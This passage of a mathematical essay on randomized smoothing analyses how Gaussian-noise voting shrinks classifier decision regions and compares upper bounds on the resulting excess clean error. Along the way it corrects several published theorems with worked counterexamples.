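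Theorem 3 is correct but adds little for two classes. Its threshold is then r/√(d − 1), and the ball disappears at a lower noise level because the median of χ² is always above d − 1. (At d = 3,072 the two levels differ only in the sixth decimal place.) The tangent-plane argument gives a stronger result for two classes. It shows that every point on the surface of the containing ball gets less than half the vote at any positive β, so every bounded region shrinks under Gaussian noise of any strength.

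The factor √c makes both bounds looser as the number of classes grows. With ten classes and 3,072 dimensions, the exact point at which the centre's share falls below one tenth is 0.0183r, barely above the two-class value, while Theorem 4 gives 0.057r. High-dimensional noise has a nearly constant length, so the centre's share drops from almost 1 to almost 0 over a narrow range of β, and the choice of threshold has little effect on the exact point. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), by Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, restates Theorem 4 with the condition that the ball must contain every input with that label. If it doesn't, other regions of the same class also contribute votes.

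A certificate requires a vote share above one half, regardless of the number of classes. With many classes, a region can therefore still win the vote at a noise level where none of its points has a certified radius. Even with two classes, the certified radius can shrink well before the region does. Mohapatra and colleagues find that the certified radius at the ball's centre first rises with β and then drops to zero, with a lower peak in higher dimensions. With exact vote shares, it would start near r for tiny β and only fall. The rise appears when something limits the share that can be established, such as a finite number of votes. With 100,000 votes and 3,072 dimensions, the centre of a ball of radius 20 has a certified radius of at most about 1.3, reached at β ≈ 0.34. The smoothed region at that noise level still has a radius of about 6.

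### Cones and other unbounded regions

A cone with half-angle θ extends to infinity but narrows to a tip, and at θ = 90° it would be a half-space. Multiplying all distances from the tip by the same factor leaves the cone unchanged, so doubling β scales the smoothed region by two about the original tip. The tip of the smoothed region therefore retreats along the axis in proportion to β, which is Mohapatra and colleagues' Theorem 6.

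In two dimensions with θ = 45°, the cone is a quarter of the plane. A point with both coordinates equal to a gets a share Φ(a/β)² of the vote, which reaches one half at a ≈ 0.545β. The tip therefore moves inward by about 0.77β along the diagonal. Far from the corner, each edge is nearly the boundary of a half-space and hardly moves, so voting only rounds off the tip.

The retreat is much greater in high dimensions. The noise has d − 1 components perpendicular to the axis, with a combined length of about β√(d − 1), and the cone at distance t from its tip has radius t·tan θ. A point on the axis keeps its label only if the cone there is wide enough to contain the perpendicular noise, so the tip retreats by about

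β√(d − 1) / tan θ.

With d = 3,072 and β = 0.25, this is 13.9 at θ = 45° and still 2.4 at θ = 80°, ten degrees short of a half-space.

Theorem 7 gives a guaranteed minimum for the retreat per unit of β. With c classes and natural logarithms it is

√( (d − 1)/(c·tan²θ) ) · ( (d − 1) − 2c·tan²θ·log(c − 1) ) / ( 2(d − 1) ).

For two classes, the logarithm is zero and the expression reduces to √(d − 1)/(2√2·tan θ), which is smaller than the high-dimensional value by a factor of about 2.8. The theorem's expression depends correctly on dimension and angle, but its value is too small.

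Theorem 5 extends this to irregular shapes. Mohapatra and colleagues call an unbounded region semi-bounded if some half-space contains it. To measure it, they choose a direction v in which it has a limit, and put it inside the cone that opens away from v and whose tip reaches the least far in that direction. The region shrinks if its own limit in the direction v moves back. Let g be the gap between the tip of this bounding cone and the region's limit. The smoothed region lies inside the smoothed cone, so it must have shrunk once the cone's tip has retreated by more than g. For two classes, the theorem guarantees this for

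β > 2√2·g·tan θ / √(d − 1).

With more classes, the threshold drops to 1/c, which makes it easier for the region to keep its points, so the cone must also be narrow enough: tan θ < √( (d − 1)/(2c·log(c − 1)) ). The half-angle can be up to 76.7° for MNIST (handwritten digits), 83.2° for CIFAR-10 and 75.2° for ImageNet. A condition like this is necessary because a half-space has at least a 1/c share on a set larger than itself, which for ten classes extends 1.28β beyond the boundary.

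Mohapatra and colleagues also claim that with two classes, every semi-bounded region other than a half-space shrinks. This is too strong, because some of these regions have no bounding cone. One example is a half-space with a small hole cut out of it. Smoothing hardly moves the boundary far from the hole, so the region's limit in the direction v stays where it was.

They also write that semi-bounded regions shrink without vanishing, whereas *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* credits them with proving that these regions eventually vanish. Both outcomes occur, depending on the region. A cone never vanishes, although any given point in it changes label once β is large enough. A slab between two parallel planes is also semi-bounded, but it does vanish. Only noise across the slab can move a point out of it, so, like the interval, it vanishes when β exceeds 1.48 times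 half its thickness, in any dimension.

The slab is the k = 1 case of a region that is a ball of radius r in k directions and unlimited in the other d − k. Noise in the unlimited directions can't move a point out of the region, so the region vanishes when the noise standard deviation reaches r divided by the square root of the median of χ² with k degrees of freedom. The relevant dimension is therefore k, the number of directions in which the region is narrow, which can be much smaller than the number of pixel values.

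### What this implies for image classifiers

For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, noise at β = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25·√3072 ≈ 13.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. At the centre of a ball-shaped region, label 1 would get less than 1% of the votes if the radius were 13.4 and over 99% if it were 14.3. Any region that fits inside a ball of radius less than 13.9 disappears in a two-class vote.

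A radius of 13.9 is large for an image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, no image is more than 27.7 from uniform mid-grey. A ball of radius 13.9 around mid-grey contains every image whose pixel values all lie between 0.25 and 0.75. A classifier that gave all of these the same label could not recognise objects in low-contrast photographs.

Mohapatra and colleagues apply their Theorem 4 to the ball that encloses the whole box. Its radius is √d/2 (they print √(d/2), but their result uses √d/2), so their bound for two classes is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 in every dimension. They conclude that a region confined to the volume spanned by the training images has no certifiable points when β ≥ 0.708. The exact threshold for this ball is lower, about 0.50.

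The box itself gives a much lower limit than the ball around it. At its centre, a noisy copy remains valid only if all 3,072 pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which has probability

( 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1 )^3072.

This share falls below one half at β ≈ 0.136 and below one tenth at β ≈ 0.148, and no other point in the box has a higher share. Any region confined to valid images therefore disappears at β = 0.25, the lowest noise level in the main ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, even by the lenient ten-class standard. At that level, noise pushes about 140 of the 3,072 values of a mid-grey picture outside the valid range.

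Yet noise-trained networks keep part of their accuracy at much higher noise levels. At β = 1, Cohen and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 44% on ImageNet, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mohapatra and colleagues, accuracy on even the worst class is still about 21%. A typical CIFAR-10 noise vector at that level has length 55.4, equal to the diagonal of the box of valid images. These networks must therefore have decision regions that extend well beyond the box, so the premise of the theorems about bounded regions does not hold for the networks used in practice.

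Clipping every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1 before classification is enough to produce such regions, because every point outside that range then gets the label of the nearest valid image. A region can also be wide in most directions and narrow in a few. If a class were confined to a ball in 10 directions and unlimited in the other 3,062, that ball would need a radius of only 3.1 to withstand noise with β = 1, compared with 55.4 for a ball in all 3,072 directions.

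This also helps to explain why high resolution isn't necessarily a handicap. Cohen and colleagues compare the same picture at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise of 0.5 on every pixel value, and observe that the larger version tolerates more noise before its content is lost. A classifier could first average each 4 × 4 block of the larger picture. Because the noise is independent across the 16 pixels, averaging cuts it from 0.5 to 0.125 and leaves the small picture intact. The classifier's output then doesn't depend on changes within a block that preserve its average, so its decision regions extend without limit in those directions. The larger picture has 16 times as many dimensions, but no more directions in which the regions are narrow.

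### Lost region and lost accuracy

Shrinkage is a statement about space, and clean error depends on where the inputs are. Let C be the set of points on which the vote changes the base classifier's label. For a fixed two-class base classifier f,

R(S_β f) − R(f) = ∫ over C of ( 2·P(Y = f(x) | X = x) − 1 )·p_X(x) dx.

If the base classifier is always right, the bracket equals 1 and the error increases by the share of the data that lies in C. Where both labels are almost equally likely, the bracket is near zero and changing the prediction barely affects the error. Where the base classifier is usually wrong, the bracket is negative and the change reduces the error.

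The volume a decision region loses can be a very misleading measure of the accuracy lost. In 3,072 dimensions with β = 0.25, voting shrinks a ball-shaped region of radius 20 to a radius of 14.4. The smaller ball has only about one part in 10⁴³⁶ of the original volume, since nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. This same shrinkage causes no new errors if all the images in the original ball are within 10 of its centre, but practically all of them get the wrong label if they are spread evenly through it.

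Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is hard to infer from geometry, and use the mismatch between the regions before and after smoothing as a substitute. Pal and Sulam object that this mismatch does not measure risk, and that a region whose bounding ball shrinks need not lie inside the original region. In the earlier example, voting alone turned the regions [−3, −1] and [1, 3] into the single interval [−1, 1]. The bounding interval shrank from [−3, 3] to [−1, 1], but the new region overlaps the old ones only at two points. The resulting error is 30%, which is higher than the 20% that would have resulted if the two regions had disappeared.

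## Upper bounds on the excess clean error

Two arguments give upper bounds on the excess clean error Δ, but the bounds favour opposite choices of training noise. Pal and Sulam's Theorem 4.2 identifies points so deep inside a decision region that neither smoothing noise nor training noise can change their label, and counts all other inputs toward the bound. An older argument about majority votes starts from the share of votes that are wrong and does not use the geometry of these regions.

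### Points deep inside a region

Take two classes, and let h(x) again be the probability that an input at x has label 1. The Bayes classifier f₀ divides the input domain into decision regions I₁, I₂ and so on. Near a boundary h may be close to one half, where a little noise is enough to flip the label. Pal and Sulam therefore choose a margin τ between 0 and ½ and keep only the confident set of each region,

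I_{k,τ} = { x in I_k : |h(x) − ½| ≥ τ }.

Start with a region where f₀ outputs 1, so that h is at least ½ + τ on the confident set. In their model, the noise-trained classifier outputs 1 wherever (h ∗ p_α)(x), the average of h over the training noise V, is at least one half. Suppose that the ball of radius r around x lies inside the confident set. Noise vectors shorter than r then contribute at least ½ + τ to the average, and longer ones contribute at least 0, so

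(h ∗ p_α)(x) ≥ (½ + τ)·P( ‖V‖ ≤ r ).

The right-hand side reaches one half when the ball contains a fraction 0.5/(0.5 + τ) of the training noise. We call the smallest such radius r_α. Every point inside the confident set and at least r_α from its edge keeps its label after noisy training.

The same reasoning applies to the smoothed classifier's vote. Let r_β be the median length of the smoothing noise. If x is at depth r_α + r_β, every point within r_β of x is at depth r_α or more, so the noise-trained classifier labels all of them 1. At least half of the noisy copies of x are within r_β of x, so the smoothed classifier outputs 1.

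Let K be the set of points at depth r_α + r_β or more in the confident set of their own region. On K, the smoothed classifier agrees with f₀ and makes the same errors. Elsewhere, the worst case is that f₀ is always right and the smoothed classifier always wrong. Therefore

Δ(α,β) ≤ P( X lies outside K ).

This is the contraction bound. We can sharpen its last step by weighting each lost input x by |2h(x) − 1|, the most that a changed label can add to the error rate at x.

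A larger margin makes r_α smaller but leaves fewer points in the confident sets. If all labels are certain, τ = ½ is the best choice, and r_α is simply the median length of the training noise. For Gaussian noise, the cost of a smaller margin depends on the dimension d:

| Margin τ | Share of noise in the ball | r_α for d = 1 | r_α for d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.67α | 55.4α |
| 0.1 | 0.833 | 1.38α | 56.1α |
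| 0.01 | 0.980 | 2.33α | 56.9α |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

In 3,072 dimensions, almost all noise vectors have nearly the same length, so even a margin of 0.01 increases r_α by less than 3%. With no margin, the ball would have to hold all of the noise, and because Gaussian noise has no maximum length, the bound would be 1 for every positive α.

Both radii are proportional to their noise levels, so as α or β grows, K can only shrink and the bound can only rise. For any fixed β, the bound is therefore lowest when the model is trained without noise (α = 0). Pal and Sulam write at one point in their appendix that the bound decreases as α increases, but the inequality they derive just before that implies the opposite. With no noise and no margin, K is the whole domain and the bound is 0, which is also the true value of Δ. With no noise but a positive margin, the unweighted bound equals the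 share of inputs with |h(X) − ½| < τ.

### One ball per region

The published theorem uses a looser form that needs less information about the regions. For each region, choose a ball with centre x̂_k and radius ω_k that lies inside the confident set. Contracting the set by r_α + r_β leaves at least a smaller ball with the same centre, so

Δ(α,β) ≤ 1 − Σ_k p_X( B( x̂_k, (ω_k − r_α − r_β)₊ ) ),

where p_X(B) is the share of inputs in the ball B, and the subscript + turns a negative radius into zero. The theorem holds for any choice of balls, so one can pick those that make the bound smallest.

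This form also grows with α and β, but it generally does not fall to zero without noise, because balls rarely fill the regions. In one dimension it can, because balls are intervals. In two dimensions, suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over a square of side 1 whose left and right halves have different labels. The largest disc in each half has a radius of ¼, and the two discs together cover π/8, or 39%, of the square, so the bound on Δ is 0.61 without noise. For a ten-dimensional cube cut the same way, it is 0.999995.

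Both forms also discard points near the outer edge of the data, because the proof places every region inside a bounded domain. CIFAR-10 pixel values range from 0 to 1, so every point in the box of valid images is within 0.5 of its surface. All points are therefore discarded once r_α + r_β exceeds 0.5, which happens at β ≈ 0.009 even without noisy training. Beyond that threshold, the theorem guarantees only that Δ is at most 1.

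Letting the regions extend beyond the box does not help much at practical noise levels. With α = β = 0.26, the contraction is at least 28.8, and every valid image lies within 27.7 of uniform mid-grey, so all images whose label differs from that of mid-grey still count as lost.

### Errors in the theorem and its extension

For regions where f₀ outputs 0, the printed theorem defines r_α as the radius of a ball containing a share 0.5/(0.5 − τ) of the noise. This is impossible, because the share exceeds one for every positive margin τ (at τ = 0.1 it is 1.25). The appendix covers only the regions with label 1. For label 0, 1 − h is at least ½ + τ on the confident set, so repeating the argument with 1 − h in place of h gives 0.5/(0.5 + τ), the same share and therefore the same radius as for label 1.

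The use of h ∗ p_α is a more serious problem, because the classifier that noisy training produces also depends on the data density. As a result, the bound can fail for a perfect learner. Suppose that 90% of the inputs lie within 0.02 of 0 on a line and have label 0, while 10% lie within 0.02 of −1 and have label 1. Let h switch from 1 to 0 at −0.5. (A trace of data in the gap would make h well defined there and change almost nothing.) With Gaussian noise at α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the contraction is 0.674 × 0.7 ≈ 0.47. Every input in the two clusters is at least 0.48 from the boundary, so the bound is 0. But a perfect learner outputs 1 only where

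0.1·exp( −(x + 1)²/(2α²) ) > 0.9·exp( −x²/(2α²) ),

which means x < −1.05. It mislabels the whole smaller cluster, and the vote does not move this flat boundary. The true Δ is 0.10.

The theorem holds with a larger radius if the data density varies by at most a factor ρ over the domain. In the worst case, the data are ρ times denser outside the ball around x than inside it, so the noise that leaves the ball counts ρ times as much. The ball must then contain a fraction ρ/(ρ + 2τ) of the training noise, which equals the original fraction when ρ = 1. With deterministic labels and ρ = 9, the fraction is 0.9, and in one dimension r_α rises from 0.67α to 1.64α. In the two-cluster example, almost no data lie between the clusters, so ρ is very large and the corrected bound gives no useful guarantee.

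The theorem also assumes a perfect learner. To relax this, Pal and Sulam let g be any learned score function, used in place of h ∗ p_α, and state in their equation 7 that

Δ for g ≤ Δ for h ∗ p_α + P( g(X) ≠ (h ∗ p_α)(X) ).

Their derivation first correctly bounds the increase in error by the probability that the two smoothed classifiers disagree at X. It then replaces that probability with the probability that the two unsmoothed functions differ at X. This step fails because the vote at X depends on the base classifier's labels all around X. In the earlier example of data on a line in a plane, two classifiers agree on every input that occurs but differ everywhere else, and their smoothed errors are 0 and one half.

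The step can fail even when the data fill the space. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [−10, 10], with label 1 on [−1, 1] and label 0 elsewhere, and the smoothing noise is uniform on [−1.95, 1.95]. With little or no training noise, the ideal base classifier is right everywhere. Smoothing doesn't change its predictions, because the region with label 1 has length 2, just over half the noise window's length of 3.9. Let g be the same classifier except that it outputs 0 on [−0.05, 0.05]. It then outputs 1 on a total length of only 1.9, less than half the window, so the smoothed classifier outputs 0 everywhere. g differs from the ideal base classifier on 0.5% of inputs, but the smoothed error rises from 0 to 10%.

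A valid version has to take account of close votes. Let p(x) be label 1's share of the ideal classifier's vote at x, and let d(x) be the probability that the two base classifiers give different labels to a noisy copy of x. The two votes can only have different winners at x if d(x) is at least |p(x) − ½|. For any δ > 0, it follows that

P( the smoothed classifiers disagree at X ) ≤ P( |p(X) − ½| < δ ) + E[d(X)]/δ.

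In the example, p is at most 0.513 on all of [−1, 1], so a small disagreement is enough to change the outcome.

One can instead require g to be within η of h ∗ p_α everywhere, including away from the data. The ball must then contain a fraction (0.5 + η)/(0.5 + τ) of the training noise, which is possible for Gaussian noise if η < τ. Pal and Sulam use this ratio in their appendix to extend a different theorem, and it also works in the contraction bound.

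### Counting wrong votes

Now let f be any base classifier, and let

W(x, y) = P( f(x + ε) ≠ y )

be the share of wrong votes for an input x with true label y. If the true label gets more than half of the votes, it wins, however many classes there are. The vote can therefore only be wrong if W ≥ ½, in which case 2W ≥ 1. Counting 1 for a wrong result and 0 for a right one, the count never exceeds 2W. Averaging over the data gives

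R(S_β f) ≤ 2·E[W(X, Y)] = 2·P( f(X + ε) ≠ Y ).

The probability on the right is the noisy error, the base classifier's error on inputs with smoothing noise added. This factor-two bound holds for any decision regions, data density or training method, so it applies to real networks as well as perfect learners. One noisy copy of each test image is enough to estimate the noisy error.

The inequality is a standard tool in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a weighted collection of classifiers on new data. Its basic results concern the Gibbs classifier, which picks one member of the collection at random for each prediction. In randomized smoothing, each noise vector ε defines one member of the collection, the function that sends x to f(x + ε), so the noisy error is the error of the Gibbs classifier. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority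 vote*, credit the factor-two bound to Langford and Shawe-Taylor (2002). Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, prove it both by the argument above and from Markov's inequality. They add that Langford and Shawe-Taylor could reduce the factor to nearly one in some circumstances.

The factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general. The bound holds with equality when exactly half of the votes are wrong on every input that the smoothed classifier misclassifies, and no votes are wrong on any other input. The following example comes close to equality. Half of the inputs lie on [−1, 1] with label 1, and the other half lie on [5, 7] with label 0. The classifier f outputs 1 only on [−1, 1], and the noise is uniform between −2.01 and 2.01. Inputs in [−1, 1] get 50.25% wrong votes, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies them, while inputs in [5, 7] get no wrong votes.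 The noisy error is 0.251 and the smoothed error is 0.5.

The bound can also be far too high. If 49% of the votes are wrong on every input, the smoothed classifier makes no errors, but the bound is 0.98.

### The spread of the wrong votes

The factor-two bound uses only the mean of W. If 20% of votes are wrong on every input, the majority vote is always right. If half the votes are wrong on 40% of inputs and none are wrong on the rest, the mean is the same, but the smoothed error can be as high as 40%. A bound that also uses the variance can distinguish these cases.

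Write N for the noisy error and assume that it is below one half. The vote can only be wrong if W exceeds its mean by at least a = ½ − N. For any t ≥ 0, Markov's inequality applied to (W − N + t)² gives

P( W − N ≥ a ) ≤ ( Var(W) + t² ) / (a + t)².

The right-hand side is smallest at t = Var(W)/a, which yields

R(S_β f) ≤ Var(W) / ( Var(W) + (½ − N)² ).

This is the C-bound, which Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues introduced to PAC-Bayes theory in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote* (2006). *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (2021) traces it to Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. But according to Lacasse and colleagues, the earlier random forest bound used the two-sided version of the inequality, which is looser and diverges as N approaches one half. Their one-sided version never exceeds 1.

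With two classes, the C-bound can also be written as

1 − (1 − 2N)² / (1 − 2D),

where D is the probability that two independent noisy copies of the same input get different labels. Estimating D requires no true labels, so one can use unlabelled images for that part. For a fixed noisy error, more disagreement gives a lower bound, because the wrong votes are then spread over more inputs.

Germain and colleagues prove that the C-bound is at most the factor-two bound, 2N, exactly when D ≥ N, and that in this range no smaller upper bound follows from the mean and variance alone. Let J be the probability that two independent noisy copies of an input are both misclassified. Since D = 2N − 2J, the condition is equivalent to J ≤ N/2. This means that after one wrong vote on an image, a second vote on it is wrong at most half of the time. The factor-two bound is smaller if most noisy errors come from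 images that the base classifier nearly always gets wrong.

Bastian and colleagues list two further bounds. The second-order bound, 4J, is lower than 2N when J < N/2, but it is never lower than the C-bound, because the difference between them is a positive multiple of (2J − N)². The binomial bound is twice the probability that at least half of n randomly drawn votes are wrong. With n = 1 it is the factor-two bound. For smoothing, it limits the ideal vote's clean error to twice that of a 100-vote ballot, if the ballot counts as wrong whenever the true label gets half of the votes or fewer. Drawing more votes brings the probability closer to the smoothed classifier's error, but the factor of two remains.

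Lacasse and colleagues compared these quantities on 11 standard datasets using AdaBoost, an algorithm that builds an ensemble from very simple classifiers. The C-bound rose almost linearly with the vote's error, while the average voter's error showed no clear relation to it. This evidence may not carry over to smoothing. Germain and colleagues prove that with n equally weighted voters whose errors are independent, the C-bound is at most 1/(n(1 − 2N)²), which falls towards zero as n grows. In smoothing, however, all voters are the same network applied to noisy copies of the image. Some images are harder to recognise under noise than others, so the voters' errors are correlated, and drawing more noise samples does not reduce Var(W).

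### Opposite advice about training noise

The factor-two bound depends on the training noise α only through the error of f_α on inputs with noise level β. A perfect learner trained at α = β minimises this error among all classifiers, because its training data have the same distribution as the noisy inputs in the vote. The bound is therefore lowest at α = β for any data distribution. Real training minimises a surrogate loss on a finite sample, so the best α for a network may only be close to β.

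The likelihood argument for α = β also minimises an upper bound, in that case on the log-loss of the vote. (Mohapatra and colleagues call it a lower bound, but Jensen's inequality goes the other way.)

The contraction bound is lowest at α = 0. The two recommendations don't contradict each other, because an upper bound need not be smallest where Δ is smallest. Each bound's recommendation is wrong in one of two earlier examples, both with uniform noise and labels determined by the input. In one example, the label is 1 on [−3, −1] and [1, 3], and the inputs are uniform on [−10, 10]. The other has a flat boundary at 0, with three quarters of the inputs in the left half of [−1, 1]. The noise levels in the table are half-widths.

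| Example | α | True Δ | Contraction bound | Factor-two bound | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two intervals, β = 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Two intervals, β = 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Flat boundary, β = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.127 |
| Flat boundary, β = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.124 |

With two intervals, the contraction bound rises from 0.60 to 0.90 even though noisy training lowers Δ. The bound's proof adds the depth lost in training to the depth lost in voting. This sum cannot account for the vote correcting some of the errors introduced by training, as it does here.

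At the flat boundary, noisy training raises Δ but lowers the factor-two bound from 0.20 to 0.15, because the shifted boundary reduces the noisy error. But most of the noisy errors at the original boundary were harmless, because they never made up more than half of the votes on any input. The C-bound partly accounts for this and is almost the same for both values of α, though still slightly lower with noisy training.

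### Bounds based on clean error

For smoothing in general, the factor-two bound cannot use the base classifier's clean error in place of its noisy error, although this would be more convenient because ordinary training reduces clean error. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, give an example in which inputs are spread evenly over two discs of radius 1 centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with a different label on each. Their base classifier labels the left disc correctly and gives every other point the right disc's label. It makes no clean errors, but the smoothed classifier is wrong on half of all inputs when β is at least 1.4826. At that noise level, smoothing would remove an infinite strip as wide as the disc, but it already removes the disc itself at 0.849.

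In this example, most noisy copies land where there are no data. One remedy would be to weight each copy's vote by the data density at its location. A perfect learner trained on noisy inputs labelled by f would produce the same classifier. The weighting removes the errors on the two discs, but Głuch and Urbanke construct a distribution on which it fails badly.

Their construction places one class in a dense central cluster and in about e^{0.118d} small clusters on a sphere around it, at a distance of β√(d/10). (They print the distance with β in place of β² under the root, but their numbers need the square.) The central cluster is e^{0.108d} times as dense as each outer one, and the base classifier errs only there. In the vote at an outer cluster, relative to that cluster's own weight of 1, the centre has a weight of about

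e^{0.108d}·e^{−0.05d} = e^{0.058d}.

The other outer clusters are at least 1.2 times as far away as the centre, so their combined weight is at most about e^{0.118d}·e^{−0.072d} = e^{0.046d}. In high dimensions, the centre determines the result of every vote, so every outer cluster gets the wrong label. At d = 3,072, the base classifier's clean error is below 10⁻¹³, but the weighted vote raises it to at least 25%.

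A few misclassified points can do this much damage because they take part in the votes of a huge number of others. Głuch and Urbanke prevent this by dividing the space into fixed cells of diameter at most ℓ. All points in a cell get the same label, the one that f gives to most of the data in that cell. Let S(ℓ) be the smallest share of inputs whose removal leaves the two classes at least ℓ apart. For classes that do not overlap, they prove that the new classifier g satisfies

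R(g) ≤ 2R(f) + 2S(ℓ).

If we remove that share of inputs, the remaining data in each cell all have the same label. If the cell gets the other label, at least half of its data must have been removed or misclassified by f, so the cell's share of the data is at most twice the share of its removed or misclassified inputs. In a correctly labelled cell, only removed inputs can get the wrong label. Adding up the cells gives the bound. This is the factor-two argument again, but each input now counts toward the label of only one cell. For example, if the classes lie on concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, S(ℓ) is zero for every ℓ below 0.3, and the clean error at most doubles.

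Robustness comes from choosing the partition at random. An adversary can only change the answer by moving the input into another cell. With a randomly shifted grid of cubes, the ball of radius r around an input crosses a cell wall with probability at most 2d^{1.5}r/ℓ. The expected robust error at radius r is therefore at most

2R(f) + 2S(ℓ) + 2d^{1.5}r/ℓ.

For CIFAR-10, even if the classes were 10 apart, keeping the last term at 0.1 would limit r to about 0.000003. A different random partition replaces d^{1.5} with a constant times d. If the data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension that meets certain curvature conditions, the surface's dimension replaces d.

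The method also needs unlabelled inputs from every cell that holds a meaningful share of the data, and the number of cells can be very large in high dimensions. Głuch and Urbanke consider sampling points uniformly from the cell instead, which would need no extra data and is closer to ordinary randomized smoothing. They do not have a guarantee for this version, because a classifier with low clean error can still make arbitrary predictions away from the data.

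## Well-separated regions and the tightness of the bound

The contraction bound rises with the training noise α, so it is lowest for training without noise. Pal and Sulam argue that this is not just the result of a loose proof. Their Theorem 4.1 describes distributions for which noisy training does increase the excess clean error Δ, and they call the bound tight for these. In all of them, the regions with label 1 are far apart relative to the reach of the noise.

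### Interference distance

The interference distance ζ measures how far apart the Bayes classifier's regions with label 1 are. The distance between two regions is the gap between their nearest points. With more than two regions there are several gaps, and Pal and Sulam summarise them in three ways:

- The minimum interference distance is the smallest gap between any two regions. Theorem 4.1 uses this one.
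- The maximum interference distance is the largest gap. They use it for distributions on which noisy training helps.
- The average interference distance is the mean gap, divided by the size of the input domain. It appears only in their informal statements.

For the intervals [0, 1], [2, 3] and [10, 11], the gaps between pairs are 1, 7 and 9. The minimum is 1, the maximum is 9, and the average is 5.7, or 0.28 when divided by a domain length of 20. A long row of closely spaced regions likewise has a small minimum and a large maximum, so it counts as neither well separated nor closely packed.

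The value can also depend on how one divides the space. Pal and Sulam require regions without holes but do not specify the division. A ring-shaped region therefore has to be cut into pieces that touch, which makes its minimum interference distance zero.

Theorem 4.1 requires a minimum interference distance larger than the radius of the noise, which is much more than is necessary for convex regions in high dimensions. If the noise is uniform on a ball of radius α in 3,072 dimensions and a convex neighbouring region is only α/10 away from an input, less than two in 100 million noisy copies of the input land in that region, because very few noise vectors extend that far in any given direction. For Gaussian noise, the share landing in a convex neighbour at distance ζ is at most Φ(−ζ/β), which is 0.13% at ζ = 3β. At β = 0.25 this distance is 0.75, while a typical CIFAR-10 noise vector has length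 13.9. A separation of a few β therefore keeps convex regions from interfering, unless an input has very many neighbours.

### Separated balls

The theorem has four premises:

- The regions with label 1 are balls, and the minimum interference distance exceeds both α and β.
- The probability h(x) of label 1 is ½ + τ inside the balls and 0 outside.
- The noise is uniform on a ball, of radius α in training and β in voting.
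- The data density is positive everywhere in the domain.

Therefore, Δ(0,β) < Δ(α,β) whenever α and β are both positive and below the interference distance. In the paper's informal version, the result is stated for all positive noise levels, which is too strong. It fails in the earlier example with label 1 on [−3, −1] and [1, 3], where the gap is 2, the noise reaches 3, and noisy training lowers Δ from 0.30 to 0.20.

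To derive the exact excess, take a point x inside one of the balls. Training noise cannot carry inputs to x from any other ball, so the noisy average of h at x is

(h ∗ p_α)(x) = (½ + τ)·F(x),

where F(x) is the share of the noise ball around x that lies inside x's own region. The noise-trained classifier outputs 1 where F(x) is at least 1/(1 + 2τ). Since F falls as x moves away from the centre, these points form a smaller ball with the same centre. The vote shrinks this ball again by the same reasoning, with β in place of α and a threshold of one half.

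Noise added to a point between the balls may reach two of them, so these points need a separate check, which the published proof omits. In one dimension, the premise is exactly strong enough, because a gap longer than α fills more than half of any window of length 2α centred at a point in the gap, so no point there gets label 1. For any number of balls in any dimension, a separation of more than 2α is enough, because noise from a single point then cannot reach two balls.

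Let I be the union of the original balls and I_{α,β} the union of the shrunken ones. Inside I_{α,β}, the smoothed classifier makes the same errors as the Bayes classifier. In the rest of I it outputs 0, and its error rate there is ½ + τ instead of ½ − τ. Outside I both classifiers are always right. Therefore

Δ(α,β) = 2τ·[ p_X(I) − p_X(I_{α,β}) ],

Noisy training can only add to this loss. It never gives label 1 to a point outside the original regions, so the regions it produces lie inside them. Voting preserves this containment, so the final regions lie inside those that voting alone would have left. In the example with the gap of 2, by contrast, noisy training gave label 1 to the gap.

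A disc of radius 1 in the plane shows the size of the effect. Suppose the labels are certain (τ = ½), the data density is uniform, and both noise radii are 0.4. Voting alone shrinks the radius to about 0.973, so 5.4% of the disc's inputs are misclassified. Adding noisy training shrinks it to about 0.945 and roughly doubles the error, to 10.7%. Any positive α does some harm here, whereas the rule that Gao and colleagues use as a model of noisy training loses no labelings below a threshold. The results differ because their rule works on a finite set of points with gaps between them, while a continuous density has inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary.

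### Conditions for a strict loss

The theorem states a strict inequality, and the four premises alone don't guarantee one. Noisy training must first remove something. Like voting, it removes nothing from an interval with certain labels until the noise is wide enough to erase the whole interval. With α = β = 0.4, the interval [−1, 1] therefore keeps all its points, and Δ is 0 with or without noisy training. A curved boundary, as in the disc, is enough to make the region shrink. So is label noise: on a line, with τ below ½, noisy training trims each end by

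α·(1 − 2τ)/(1 + 2τ).

But τ must also be positive, because at τ = 0 both labels are equally likely inside the regions, so every prediction there has the same expected error.

At least one region must also survive voting alone. Under uniform noise on a ball, voting erases a region of radius r in d dimensions once β exceeds 2^{1/d}·r. If voting alone erases every region, Δ equals 2τ·p_X(I) for every α. The theorem allows this case because it permits any β up to the interference distance, however small the regions are. Choosing regions with radii of at least ζ rules it out, since they survive every permitted β.

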